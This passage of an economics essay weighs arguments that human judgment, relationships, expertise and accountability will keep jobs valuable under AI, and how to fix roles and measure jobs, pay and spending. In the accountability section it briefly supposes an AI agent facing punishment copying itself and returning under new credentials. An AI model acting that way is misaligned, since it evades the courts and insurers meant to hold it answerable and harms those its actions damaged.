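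He also disputes what we can infer from the spending of today's rich. In a comment under Imas's essay, he points out that the rich have spent more than the poor on handmade things since the Dark Ages, yet the share spent on human performers is still about zero even though society has become hundreds of times richer. Comparing rich and poor households at one date shows how spending differs with income when everyone has the same choice of products, but over a century that choice changes too. Both economists cite Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer US households spend relatively more on labor-intensive goods, and that the US labor share fell anyway as the country grew richer.

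Imas replies that singers and ballerinas are "red herrings", as he told Lichtenberg, and that he is thinking of baristas, nurses, teachers and doctors. In a joint interview of both economists by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he describes a doctor who now spends much of the day on insurance forms and phone calls. If software did all of that and patients would still pay more to hear the diagnosis from a person, the job would become relational. Imas also argues that today's rich, unlike medieval lords, already choose between handmade goods and excellent automated ones, so their choices do carry information.

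His reply answers the point about singers, but it makes his own figure of 50 million jobs harder to use. That figure counts everyone in those sectors, and most of them do things no machine has been able to do. Trammell says this is the main reason haircuts, nursing and teaching have kept their workers. The size of these sectors today is therefore weak evidence of how much buyers value a human as such. Imas concedes that nobody has the data to sort jobs into relational and other work. He proposes asking people what they would pay for a fully automated service and for the same service with one human task left in it.

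The two economists might agree about 2035, because Trammell makes a claim about the very long run and expects the taste for human services to slow the fall of the labor share. A ten-year forecast could still give some evidence. The outcome would favor Trammell if real incomes rise and households shift spending from in-person services to automated products that didn't exist in 2025.

### Judgment and cheap prediction

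The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb treat AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. A decision also needs judgment, by which they mean working out how good or bad each possible outcome would be. In an interview, Agrawal says that only people can weigh values, preferences and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). It seems to follow that judgment will become more valuable as prediction gets cheaper.

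Their papers are more guarded. In *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (2018), they found that prediction and judgment are complements (more of one raises the value of the other) only while judgment is not too difficult. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they concluded that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgment and lowers it for others. They also expected people to hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved the result.

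Their most recent version, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), separates two kinds of judgment. Opportunity judgment is noticing that something could be better. In their model a worker spots a possible improvement in each round with probability $\gamma$, gains a net benefit $M$ from making it, and stops after failing to spot one. The expected value of the whole job is

$$V=\frac{\gamma M}{1-\gamma}.$$

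A worker with $\gamma=0.5$ produces $M$ in total, and one with $\gamma=0.9$ produces $9M$. If a tool doubles $M$, the weaker worker gains $M$ and the stronger one gains $9M$. The tool therefore adds more to the output of people who are better at spotting opportunities.

Payoff judgment is knowing what to do once the situation is clear, such as which treatment to give after a diagnosis. Better tools don't always make it more valuable. An AI that helps with diagnosis also leads the physician to put in less effort, and if effort drops far enough, the tool no longer complements the physician's judgment.

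These results are about how productive people with good judgment become, so pay is the natural thing to forecast. They don't imply any particular number of jobs, since a hospital might pay three excellent decision-makers very well and dismiss thirty average ones. The results also depend on people supplying the judgment, but the 2025 paper treats generative AI as supplying some of both kinds.

How long people will keep supplying judgment is disputed. Agrawal and colleagues think full automation may become less likely as tools improve, because someone would have to specify the right judgments in advance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contests this with a model in which the boundary of what needs a human moves as machines get better at measuring results. The scarce resource in that model is people's time for checking, since one person can judge the work of one AI agent but not of a hundred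 running at once. Partnerships between people and AI may also be temporary. In chess and Go, teams of humans and computers briefly beat either alone, until better programs made the humans unnecessary.

Even if human judgment is always needed, the amount needed may be modest. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) models evaluation, auditing and exception handling as work that never ends because tasks and standards keep changing, and estimates that this work would take up 5 to 7 percent of labor in the long run. Pay per worker could also fall. In one scenario in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ both people and AI, human coordinators keep their jobs as AI improves, but their wages fall.

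Another kind of judgment is deciding what one wants, which nobody else can take over. A couple planning a house will always have to choose what they like, but they do this as customers, without pay, so it doesn't give anyone a job.

### Expertise and the tasks that remain

Autor and Thompson explain why pay rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks by looking at which tasks computers took over. Accounting software took over filing and arithmetic, the easier part of the job. The remaining work required training, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. Inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, the difficult part of the job. Almost anyone could do the remaining counting and stocking, so more people entered the job and pay fell.

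To test this more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks of 303 US occupations over about four decades. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words tied to a particular field. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by 18 percent, and employment tended to fall relative to other occupations. Losing tasks of any kind separately reduced employment. The explanation for the clerks isn't certain. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that bookkeeping jobs may instead have disappeared because firms needed only so much bookkeeping.

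This argument doesn't favor judgment or relationships as such. If AI learns to diagnose illness, doctors lose some of their most expert work, and nurse practitioners may be able to take cases that only doctors could handle before. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, expect that doctors' pay might then fall while nurse practitioners' pay rises. In software, they expect AI to help senior engineers by removing routine coding and to hurt junior engineers by removing the work they were hired to do.

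The theory can explain either a rise or a fall in pay, so it is easy to fit to any outcome afterwards. A forecaster who relies on it should write down in advance which tasks they expect AI to take over and whether those are the easy or the difficult ones in that job.

The theory also assumes that some tasks remain for people. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will have jobs much like today's in 2030, and less certain about 2040 and 2050. They take seriously a future in which machines do everything better and more cheaply than people, so that human expertise has no scarcity value.

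### Someone to hold accountable

Some people expect human roles to persist because somebody has to answer for mistakes. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, defines an agent as accountable to a forum, such as a court or a board, if the forum can ask for information about the agent's actions, discuss that information with the agent, and punish it. Kun writes that today's AI fails this test too often. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in smaller companies, applies the same reasoning to office work. An agent may check an invoice, but the finance department remains responsible for paying it.

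*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that human accountability can matter even where AI performs the task more accurately. In the conversation with Patel, Imas gives the example of lawyers. Clients pay partly for someone who will take responsibility for the advice, and licensing rules keep humans involved however good the software is.

Trammell replies that such rules are transitional, because societies have reorganized their institutions many times and the more efficient arrangements tend to win. Lawyers have already proposed ways to do without a responsible human. Maritime law allows claims against a ship itself, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests treating an AI agent similarly and requiring it to hold funds or insurance against the damage it may cause. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law will need the option of holding AI agents responsible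 alongside or instead of the people behind them. A serious practical obstacle is that an agent facing punishment might copy itself and return under new credentials. A forecast based on accountability therefore depends mostly on how law and insurance develop.

It also leaves open how many people would have jobs and what they would do. One person might sign for the work of a thousand agents. *The Integrator Advantage* warns of employees who serve as "liability buffers", formally responsible for what a system produces but lacking the time, evidence or authority to reject it. A question that only asked whether a human approves each decision would resolve "yes" even if every approver were in that position.

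### Which argument predicts which outcome

| Argument | Number of jobs | Pay per worker | Total pay | Share of spending | Human performance | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers want a human (Imas) | Many in care, teaching and hospitality | No clear prediction | Substantial, perhaps a smaller share of income | Rises for relational work | People keep the part that customers value | Spending moves away from relational work as incomes rise |
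| New products absorb the spending (Trammell) | No clear prediction | May rise | Falls toward zero as a share of income | Stays small or falls for human-made goods | Continues on a small scale | Human services gain share even where machines match them |
| Judgment complements prediction (Agrawal and colleagues) | No clear prediction | Rises for people with good judgment | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | People keep making decisions | People with good judgment lose their pay advantage as tools improve |
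| Expertise depends on the tasks left (Autor and Thompson) | Moves opposite to pay | Rises if AI takes easy tasks, falls if it takes expert ones | Could go either way | No clear prediction | People keep what AI can't do | Pay falls where AI took only easy tasks |
| Someone must be accountable | At least a few | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | A person approves the result | Courts and insurers accept decisions that no person answers for |

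The gaps in the table matter as much as the entries because evidence for one claim may have little bearing on another. Evidence that well-paid experts are earning even more would support Agrawal and colleagues' claim but hardly bear on Imas's. Growth in care jobs would fit Imas's argument, but an aging population could also cause it.

An extreme example shows how the five meanings can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a country has 200,000 therapists who earn $70,000 each. Ten years later, AI conducts nearly all therapy, and 10,000 human therapists serve wealthy clients and earn $2.1 million each, after inflation. The number of jobs has fallen by 95 percent, but pay per worker has risen thirtyfold and total pay has risen from $14 billion to $21 billion. If national income has doubled, therapists' share of it has fallen by a quarter, and so has the share of spending that goes to them.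 Hardly any therapy sessions have a human therapist.

Human therapy has therefore stayed valuable by pay per worker and by total pay in dollars, but lost value by every other measure. A newspaper could truthfully report that human connection had never been worth more, even though 190,000 people had lost their occupation. Trammell describes a similar possibility for a whole economy, where a few top entertainers keep the labor share up while everyone else's wages shrink as a share of GDP. Anyone who makes the claim to reassure students or workers probably means that there will be jobs at decent pay, and should forecast employment and pay together.

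### Being better and being preferred

Buyers may choose a human because the human does the work better, or because they want a human even when a machine does it just as well. Better AI directly undermines only the first reason. A patient who picks a human radiologist for accuracy has no reason to do so once software is more accurate. But people still spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs, even though programs have long been stronger than any player.

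Better AI can still weaken a preference for humans indirectly, either for Trammell's reason about time or because people get used to machines. The preference also varies by product. In the experiments in *Creative destruction* (2026), buyers preferred AI-designed games even after learning that no human had been involved. The judgment and expertise arguments rest mainly on people being better at something, while Imas's argument rests on preference. Accountability adds a third reason, that the law or an insurer requires a human whether or not the customer cares.

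Employment figures can't distinguish between these reasons. If the United States still has more than three million nurses in 2035, that could be because patients want them, because the law requires them, or because robots still can't safely lift a patient out of bed. Only the first would support the claim about relationships. A forecaster can pair each question about jobs with one about capability, such as whether a system has matched human nurses on a named set of tasks by the same date. If machines have caught up and the jobs remain, much of the remaining employment must be due to preference, law, or firms being slow to change. If machines haven't caught up, the employment figures provide almost no evidence about whether people prefer a human.

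## Deciding in advance which roles count

A forecast that judgment work will hold up until 2035 can't fail if the forecaster can later define judgment work as whatever survived. Suppose that by 2035 there are more managers and fewer claims adjusters, the people who work out what an insurer should pay. The forecaster can say that managing takes judgment and that settling claims was mostly procedure. If adjusters had gained jobs and managers had lost them, the forecaster could have said that adjusters negotiate with upset people while managers pass on reports.

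Forecasters can make this mistake in good faith. Almost every job involves some judgment, and when software takes over the routine part of a job, judgment makes up more of what remains, so the surviving jobs do look like judgment work afterwards. To avoid the mistake, forecasters have to fix the list of roles beforehand. They can do this by naming occupations, calculating a score from public data, or asking several raters to classify tasks without knowing the forecast.

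### Naming occupations

A named list consists of SOC codes, such as 13-1031 for claims adjusters and 23-1011 for lawyers. It is the easiest kind of list to resolve, because anyone can look up those codes in OEWS.

The weakness of a list of named occupations is that the forecaster chooses the names. Someone who expects relational work to persist will think of nurses and therapists but may forget receptionists and telemarketers, who also talk to people all day. The list then holds only the jobs that already looked safe in 2026. It helps to write an inclusion rule first and then let someone who doubts the forecast add any occupation that meets it.

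### Scoring occupations with O*NET

O*NET surveys people about their job conditions, so a forecaster can use their answers as a score. The item "Contact With Others" measures how much contact a job requires, in person, by telephone or otherwise. "Frequency of Decision Making" measures how often the worker must make decisions that affect other people, or the employer's money or reputation. The answers below come from the O*NET OnLine pages *Registered Nurses*, *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* and *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive*.

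| Item and answer | Nurses | Claims adjusters | Secretaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with others: constant | 91% | 72% | 87% |
| Consequential decisions: every day | 65% | 93% | 38% |
| Impact of decisions: very important results | 55% | 72% | at most 35% |
| Freedom to make decisions: a lot | 49% | 57% | at most 49% |

A simple score averages the first two rows, which cover relationships and judgment. Claims adjusters get 82.5, nurses 78 and secretaries 62.5. A cutoff of 60 keeps all three occupations, a cutoff of 70 drops the secretaries, and a cutoff of 80 leaves only the adjusters.

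The cutoff can decide the outcome of the forecast. There are about 3.4 million registered nurses, 1.9 million secretaries of this kind and 356,000 claims adjusters. Suppose that by 2035 the number of nurses has grown by 10 percent and the other two occupations have each shrunk by 20 percent. Employment in "judgment and relational work" would then have fallen by 2 percent with a cutoff of 60, risen by 7 percent with a cutoff of 70, or fallen by 20 percent with a cutoff of 80.

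Adjusters rank above nurses partly because O*NET's contact item counts telephone calls, and every adjuster in the survey reported making or taking calls daily. The item measures how much contact a job involves, not how much the buyer values it. A patient might care about dealing with a human, while a claimant phoning about a dented car may not care much.

Using other items changes the ranking. O*NET also rates the importance of general work activities from 0 to 100. Nurses score 89 for making decisions and 85 for maintaining relationships, an average of 87. *Claims Adjusters, Examiners, and Investigators* and *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants, Except Legal, Medical, and Executive*, two pages on a careers site that republishes an older O*NET release, list 87 and 75.25 for adjusters, an average of 81, and 56.5 and 69 for secretaries, an average of 63. Nurses now rank first, and a cutoff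 of 80 keeps both nurses and adjusters. A real score should take all its figures from one release.

Nurses score 99 on "Assisting and Caring for Others", so adding it raises their average to 91. Secretaries score 54.25 on it and end up just under 60. The careers site lists no score for adjusters, probably because it leaves out activities rated below 50. Adjusters would average 54 if the forecaster counted the missing score as zero and 71 if they counted it as 50. With a cutoff of 60, that choice determines whether adjusters are on the list, so the rule also has to cover missing scores.

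Relying on a single item is riskier still. Singulariki's *Frequency of Decision Making*, on a website that republishes O*NET data, ranks 894 occupations by their score from 1 to 5 on that item alone. Family doctors score 5.00, but motorboat operators score 4.99, bicycle repairers 4.97 and parking enforcement workers 4.87. Software developers score 2.42 and mathematicians 2.25. The item measures how often workers make decisions that affect others, not how hard those decisions are, and a bicycle repairer makes such decisions with every customer.

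Whichever items the forecaster chooses, they should score them from a single O*NET release and never recalculate. According to O*NET OnLine's *Updates*, the adjusters' answers date from 2022, so newer ones will probably replace them before 2035. If AI takes over the paperwork by then, the remaining adjusters will report more contact and more decisions than adjusters did in 2022. A score recalculated in 2035 would then favor the jobs that survived, just as choosing the roles in 2035 would.

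O*NET's ratings come from samples, so an occupation near the cutoff may fall on one side of it partly by chance. The *work_context* table gives a sample size and a standard error for each rating, which lets a forecaster identify these occupations. The simplest remedy is to publish the list at two or three cutoffs and say beforehand which one counts.

### Blind ratings

Raters can classify tasks directly, which comes closer to what people mean by judgment than a survey item does. The forecaster takes task descriptions from O*NET, removes the occupation names, shuffles the descriptions and asks several people or AI models the same question about each, such as "Does doing this well require weighing goals that conflict?" The raters should not know the forecast or consider whether AI could do the task. If they consider that, "judgment" will come to mean "safe from AI", as in effect happened in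 Frey and Osborne's training labels.

Two of the three tasks that O*NET rates as most important for nurses are record-keeping: recording medical information and vital signs (94 out of 100) and maintaining detailed reports (92). Modifying treatment plans in response to a patient's condition scores 84. Raters who weight tasks by importance may therefore find less judgment in nursing than the public would expect.

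The raters' agreement should appear with the list. Raw agreement is misleading when most tasks get the same label, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each rater labels 70 of 100 tasks as judgment and they agree on 80. They would agree on $0.7^2+0.3^2=58$ percent by chance, so kappa is $0.22/0.42$, or about 0.52. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value near 0.5 means that the definition still leaves a lot to the rater's interpretation, and the forecaster should rewrite the question or drop the disputed tasks.

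Labels can be wrong even when agreement is high. Two language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake about what claims adjusters do. Using both people and models to label roles, and reporting the exact prompt and model version, makes the result easier to check.

### Why AI exposure is the wrong list

Nearly every occupation already has AI exposure scores, but a low score may not be enough to classify an occupation as "human work". BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, combines five such scores and shows how researchers build them.

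Three of the five are theoretical. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked survey respondents whether ten AI applications, as of 2020, relate to the abilities that jobs require. Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. If a model could do this alone for a share $D$ of an occupation's tasks, and with additional software for a further share $S$, its exposure is

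$$D+wS,$$

where $w$ is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how much the software-dependent tasks should count. An occupation with $D=0.3$ and $S=0.4$ therefore scores 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Three weights and two kinds of rater make six measures. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied the same framework using GPT-3.5 Turbo, with $w=0.5$.

The other two scores use records of what people do with AI. Anthropic matched conversations with its model Claude, and requests sent to it by software, to O*NET tasks. Microsoft matched conversations with its assistant Copilot to O*NET work activities. Both companies infer an occupation's exposure from the kind of task, without knowing the users' occupations. If many people ask Claude to draft contracts, lawyers' exposure rises even if none of those people are lawyers.

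To combine the five scores, BLS replaced each with a percentile rank, the share of occupations that score lower. It estimated the 211 missing ranks, out of 4,155, from the other sources and the occupation's major group. It then took each occupation's median rank across the three theoretical scores and across the two usage scores, and used a clustering algorithm, which groups items with similar numbers, to sort 831 occupations into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

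BLS warns that a category, whether "very high" or "low", is not a forecast of employment, wages, adoption or the replacement of workers. The categories don't separate AI that replaces a worker from AI that helps one. They are also relative, so if AI became able to do twice as much of every job, no occupation would change category. The theoretical scores are based on AI no better than that of mid-2023, which falls far short of the models people used in 2026.

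Choosing occupations for their low AI exposure would produce the wrong list, even with an up-to-date score. A forecaster who wants to test whether judgment and relationships keep their value needs jobs that rely heavily on both, whatever AI can do in them, and many such jobs are highly exposed. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), a report published by OpenAI, rates business, management and legal jobs as far more exposed than construction and cleaning. A list of unexposed occupations would mostly test whether robots remain bad at manual work. Exposure works better as a second column beside the judgment score, so that the forecaster can compare equally exposed occupations that need different amounts of judgment.

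### Adding reasons to keep a human

Richmond also starts from exposure but adds "human necessity", an estimate of how hard it is to do without a person. Regulatory and accountability necessity applies where a licensed or responsible person must approve the result. For example, court reporters are near the top of some exposure rankings, but in most places the law requires a human to certify the transcript. Relational necessity applies where the service depends on trust, care, persuasion or teaching, and physical necessity where someone has to act in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assigned the categories and estimated how much more of each occupation's output people would buy if the price fell by 10 percent.

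Richmond combines the three measures and puts 18 percent of US jobs at higher risk of automation in the short term. Another 24 percent need people but may need fewer of them, 12 percent could grow because cheaper services attract more customers, and 46 percent should see less immediate change.

Necessity is closer than exposure to what a forecaster of relational work needs, but it doesn't provide a ready-made list of roles. When an occupation fits more than one kind of necessity, Richmond gives priority to physical necessity, then regulatory, then relational. The report names nurses as an example of relational necessity, yet it also describes physical and accountability necessity as central to their work. Applied strictly, the priority rule would classify nurses as physical, so a forecaster who kept only the relational group would leave them out. The strict definition also excludes customer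 service representatives, although many customers still prefer to talk to a person, which is what Imas means by relational work.

The method is also somewhat circular, because it looks for occupations whose workers are "difficult to remove" even if AI does more of the thinking. A forecast that these occupations will keep their workers mostly tests whether GPT-5.4 identified them correctly. That is a legitimate test as long as someone freezes the list, but it provides little evidence about whether judgment and relationships were why the workers stayed.

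So far, unemployment has not risen most in the three groups that AI affects most. Richmond finds that between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of those groups, and by 0.6 points among people in jobs with "less immediate change". Richmond presents the groups as a map of where pressure may appear first, not as a forecast of job losses.

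SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, asked workers instead of a model. In its April 2026 survey for *Automation, AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*, 14,245 people reported how much of their job was automated and whether any nontechnical barrier would stop automation from replacing them. The options were legal requirements, customers' preference for a person, the lower cost of human labor and the employer's own policies. SHRM estimates that 60.4 percent of jobs have at least one of these barriers. Only 5.1 percent of jobs, about 7.9 million, were at least half automated and had none.

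Customer preference was the most common barrier, and it matters most for relational work. Workers cited it in 62.7 percent of the jobs that had a barrier, down from 73.6 percent in 2025. As a share of all jobs, it fell from about 47 to 38 percent in one year. SHRM suggests that customers may be getting used to AI, but it can't tell from the data. The survey also relies on what workers believe about their customers, and workers have reasons to think they are hard to replace.

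The barriers changed too much between the two surveys to define a list that has to last a decade. In 2025 they were most common among healthcare practitioners, at 70.6 percent. In 2026 computer and mathematical occupations led with 78.2 percent, while food preparation and serving, which includes Imas's baristas, came last with 49.6 percent. SHRM thinks that people who use AI heavily may have learned where people are still needed. That is plausible, and it would mean that the answers partly reflect experience with AI, so a list built from them in 2027 could look different again.

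SHRM finds that job postings have fallen more since November 2022 in occupations with more jobs at high risk. Postings fell by about 25 percent in the half of occupations with the lowest risk and by around 40 percent or more in the rest. SHRM's risk measure combines automation with the absence of barriers, so the difference doesn't show that barriers protected jobs.

### Levanon's test and the case for codifiability

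The labor economist Gad Levanon asked in 2026 whether exposure scores had picked out the jobs that shrank. He used OEWS to compare growth in 2015–19 with growth in 2023–25, leaving out the pandemic years. Because an occupation can shrink simply when its industry does, he estimated

$$\Delta\log E_{oi}=a_i+b_o+\varepsilon_{oi},$$

where $E_{oi}$ is employment of occupation $o$ in industry $i$, $a_i$ is the growth common to the industry, and $b_o$ is the growth specific to the occupation. If employment in retail falls by 2 percent and retail bookkeepers fall by 5 percent, only the extra 3 points count toward bookkeepers.

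He then compared $b_o$ for 2023–25 with exposure across 29 groups of white-collar occupations. If exposed jobs were disappearing, the correlation should be clearly negative. It was +0.28 for Felten, Raj and Seamans's score and +0.05 for Eloundou and colleagues' score. Managers, analysts and lawyers, who rank among the most exposed on the Felten score, mostly kept growing. Relative to the average job, information and record clerks went from growing 0.8 percent a year to shrinking 4.4 percent a year, and the 2.9 million customer service representatives went from growing 3.2 percent to shrinking 4.2 percent.

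With only 29 groups, the correlations are imprecise. A rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.59 for the Felten score and from −0.32 to 0.41 for the Eloundou score. The test is evidence against a strong link between exposure and job loss, but it could have missed a modest one. It also covers only about 46 percent of employment. Levanon had to exclude occupations concentrated in a single industry, which removes most of healthcare and education, including much of the work that people call relational.

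Levanon thinks a better dividing line is codifiability, meaning how far a job can be reduced to a procedure that someone can specify and then check. Like Autor and Thompson, he looks at the tasks that remain after automation. A records clerk has few left, while a manager still has to persuade people, coordinate them and answer for the result. Codifiability differs from the older distinction between routine and nonroutine work. Translation, for example, is skilled and nonroutine, but its output is increasingly easy to specify and evaluate. Levanon's distinction is close to the one Stanford economists have drawn between codified and tacit knowledge in studying young workers.

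Levanon's best evidence comes from neighboring occupations. The number of programmers, who write code to someone else's specification, fell between 2023 and 2025, while the number of software developers, who design the software, grew by about 2 percent a year and data scientists by about 17 percent. A general hiring slowdown wouldn't obviously hit the more codifiable job in each pair harder. But Levanon acknowledges that part of the fall in programmers is relabeling, and that his method can't show that the break began with generative AI. A commenter under his essay adds that firms overhired office staff between 2020 and 2022. If firms hired too many clerks in particular, adjusting for industry wouldn't remove the effect of that overhiring.

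A deeper problem is that Levanon gives no codifiability score that he fixed before looking at the data. Secretaries, for example, were the classic victims of earlier office automation, but in his data they improved from −2.5 to +0.9 percent a year. Levanon suggests that earlier software had already removed the codifiable tasks and that the remaining secretaries do judgment and coordination, but he concedes that this reading is post hoc. O*NET only partly supports it. Secretaries have constant contact with people, but only 38 percent of those in the largest secretarial occupation make consequential decisions every day, and their task list still includes filing, copying and scheduling.

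A forecaster could fix this by collecting blind ratings of codifiability now. For each task, raters would judge whether someone could write down in advance what a correct result looks like, and whether another person could check the result without redoing the work. For an adjuster, examining claim forms to determine coverage would probably get two yeses, and negotiating a settlement would probably get two noes. An occupation's score would be the share of its tasks with two yeses, weighted by task importance.

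Claims adjusters would then be a useful test case because the two definitions disagree about them, so their employment can help show which definition predicts better. The O*NET score built from contact and decisions puts them at the top of judgment and relational work, while Levanon counts them among the codifiable jobs and expects their employment to start shrinking within two or three years. Nurses would be less informative if both definitions count them as protected.

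## Measuring jobs, pay and spending

After fixing a list of roles, forecasters have to choose what to measure. Public statistics cover four of the five meanings of "stay valuable": jobs, pay per worker, total pay and share of spending. Any of these can rise while the work is in decline, so forecasters need to know what else affects them.

### Jobs as a share of all jobs

An occupation's employment share is

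$$s_i=\frac{E_i}{\sum_j E_j},$$

where $E_i$ is the number of jobs in occupation $i$. OEWS gives both parts of the fraction every year, though the CPS is the better source for roles with many self-employed people. Recessions affect the share less than the number of jobs, because they lower the top and the bottom of the fraction together.

An occupation's share of employment is misleading when other jobs disappear. Suppose that 3.4 million nurses work in an economy with 155 million jobs, a share of 2.2 percent. If AI eliminates 15 million other jobs and the number of nurses stays the same, the share rises to 2.4 percent. A question about the share alone would then resolve in favor of relational work, even though nursing had added no jobs. Forecasters should therefore ask about the number of jobs as well as the share.

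Neither figure measures hours. OEWS counts a part-time job as one job, so if hospitals cut every nurse from 36 hours a week to 24, the survey would show no change in nursing employment. A forecaster can estimate total hours from the CPS, though for a small occupation the CPS's sampling error may be larger than the change being forecast.

### Relative pay

The simplest measure of relative pay is the median wage in a role divided by the median wage of all workers. In May 2024, the OEWS medians were $93,600 for registered nurses and $49,500 for all occupations, a ratio of 1.89.

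The ratio of a role's pay to the average worker's pay depends partly on the kind of people who hold the role. Suppose workers with a degree earn $80,000 on average, the rest earn $45,000, and 40 percent of workers have a degree. The average worker then earns $59,000, so a role that pays $65,000 seems to carry a 10 percent premium. But if 90 percent of the people in the role have degrees, workers with the same mix of education earn $76,500 on average, and the role pays 15 percent less than that.

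A regression can make this correction for several characteristics at once. The usual form is

$$\ln w_i=\alpha+\beta R_i+\gamma' X_i+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the hourly pay of worker $i$, $R_i$ is 1 if the worker has the role and 0 if not, and $X_i$ stands for the worker's education, age and place. The coefficient $\beta$ is the wage premium in logarithms. If it is 0.15, people in the role earn about 16 percent more than people of the same age and education in the same place. The data can come from the CPS, which asks about a quarter of its households about pay each month.

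Many people in the CPS don't say what they earn. The Census Bureau fills each gap with the pay of a similar respondent, but it matches people by broad occupational group, so a nurse's missing wage may come from a teacher. *Match Bias in Wage Gap Estimates Due to Earnings Imputation* (Hirsch and Schumacher, 2004) showed that such matching pulls estimated wage premiums toward zero. If a third of the wages in a role come from people outside it, a true premium of 15 percent shows up as about 10 percent. A forecaster can avoid this by dropping the filled-in wages, and the question's rules should include this step.

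Even a well-estimated premium depends on what other workers earn. If AI lowers the pay of analysts and accountants by a fifth while nurses' pay only keeps up with inflation, the premium for nursing rises. Someone who looks only at the premium would wrongly conclude that hospitals value nurses more. Reporting the role's inflation-adjusted pay alongside the premium helps prevent this mistake, because that pay would show no change.

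### What employers have paid for social skills

David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) is the best-known evidence that employers reward social skills. Deming scored occupations on four O*NET items: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that required a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US labor force, while jobs that required a lot of math but little social interaction shrank by 3.3 points. Employment and pay grew especially fast in jobs that required a lot of both math and social interaction.

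Growth in social jobs could reflect a change in the kind of person entering them, so Deming also used data on individuals. He compared two groups of young Americans from long-running government surveys, one that entered work in the 1980s and one that entered around 2000. Holding other skills constant, social skills raised pay and the chance of full-time work much more in the later group.

Swedish records gave a similar result. *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (Per-Anders Edin and colleagues, 2022) used scores that psychologists gave young men in interviews for military service, which reflected traits such as persistence, emotional stability and sociability. Between 1992 and 2013, the pay advantage of men with high scores grew, mostly in the private sector and among high earners. It also grew relative to the advantage of men who did well on reasoning tests.

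Both studies end about a decade before chatbots could hold a conversation, so they describe a time when machines competed with analytical skill much more than with social skill. In Deming's model, people with good social skills can divide work among themselves more efficiently, which lets each of them specialize. That supports a forecast that firms will pay for people who work well in teams, but gives little reason to expect customers to pay extra for a human. If firms replace much of a team with AI agents, there might also be fewer colleagues to coordinate with.

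These surveys of individuals are run too rarely to resolve a question by a set date. A forecaster could instead hold today's O*NET social scores fixed, attach them to workers in the CPS, and repeat the regression every year with the score in place of $R_i$. The question would be whether the coefficient is larger in 2035 than in 2025.

### The wage bill and the composition effect

The wage bill is everything employers pay for a kind of work. A role's share of the total wage bill is

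$$b_i=\frac{E_i\bar w_i}{\sum_j E_j\bar w_j}=s_i\times\frac{\bar w_i}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar w_i$ is mean pay in the role and $\bar w$ is mean pay in the whole economy. It equals the employment share times relative mean pay, so it combines the two earlier measures in one number. It needs means, because a median times a headcount is not a total.

OEWS publishes both employment and mean pay, and 3.4 million nurses at a mean of $101,420 come to about $345 billion a year. That total is too high because the Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates annual pay by multiplying an hourly wage by 2,080 hours, which assumes that everyone works full time all year. If nurses average 36 hours a week, the total is nearer $310 billion. The error is larger for waiters and childcare workers, many of whom work part time. A forecaster can correct it with hours from the CPS.

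A role's share of total wages can rise while its share of national income falls. If wages make up 60 percent of national income and a role gets 2 percent of wages, it gets 1.2 percent of national income. If AI then shifts income to the owners of machines until wages make up only 35 percent, the role could get 3 percent of wages but only 1.05 percent of national income.

Mean pay can also rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs, which is likely to be a serious problem in forecasts about AI. Suppose a role has 40 juniors at $20 an hour and 60 seniors at $40, for an average of $32. Employers then let 20 of the juniors go because software does their work. The remaining 80 people earn an average of $35, an increase of 9.4 percent, although nobody got a raise. Total hourly pay falls 12.5 percent, from $3,200 to $2,800.

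This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from who is counted. We can separate it from real raises by splitting the change in average pay between two dates, 0 and 1, into two parts:

$$\bar w_1-\bar w_0=\sum_g s_{g0}\,(w_{g1}-w_{g0})+\sum_g (s_{g1}-s_{g0})\,w_{g1}.$$

Here $g$ is a group, such as juniors, and $s_g$ is the group's share of the people in the role. The first sum is the raise people would have had if the mix had stayed the same, which is zero in the example. The second sum is the effect of the changing mix. The juniors' share falls from 40 to 25 percent and the seniors' share rises from 60 to 75 percent, which adds $0.15\times 40-0.15\times 20=3$ dollars and accounts for the whole increase.

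Medians don't solve the problem. In the example, the median stays at $40 even though a fifth of the workers have left. If the role had started with 60 juniors and 40 seniors, and 30 juniors had left, the median would have doubled from $20 to $40.

The effect can also make a growing role look like a failing one. If all 100 people in the original example get a 5 percent raise and employers hire 40 more juniors at the new rate of $21, average pay falls from $32 to $30, while total pay rises by 31 percent.

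In April 2020, during the pandemic, US employers cut 20.5 million jobs, and average hourly earnings rose by $1.34 to $30.01, nearly 5 percent in a month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed much of the increase to job losses among lower-paid workers.

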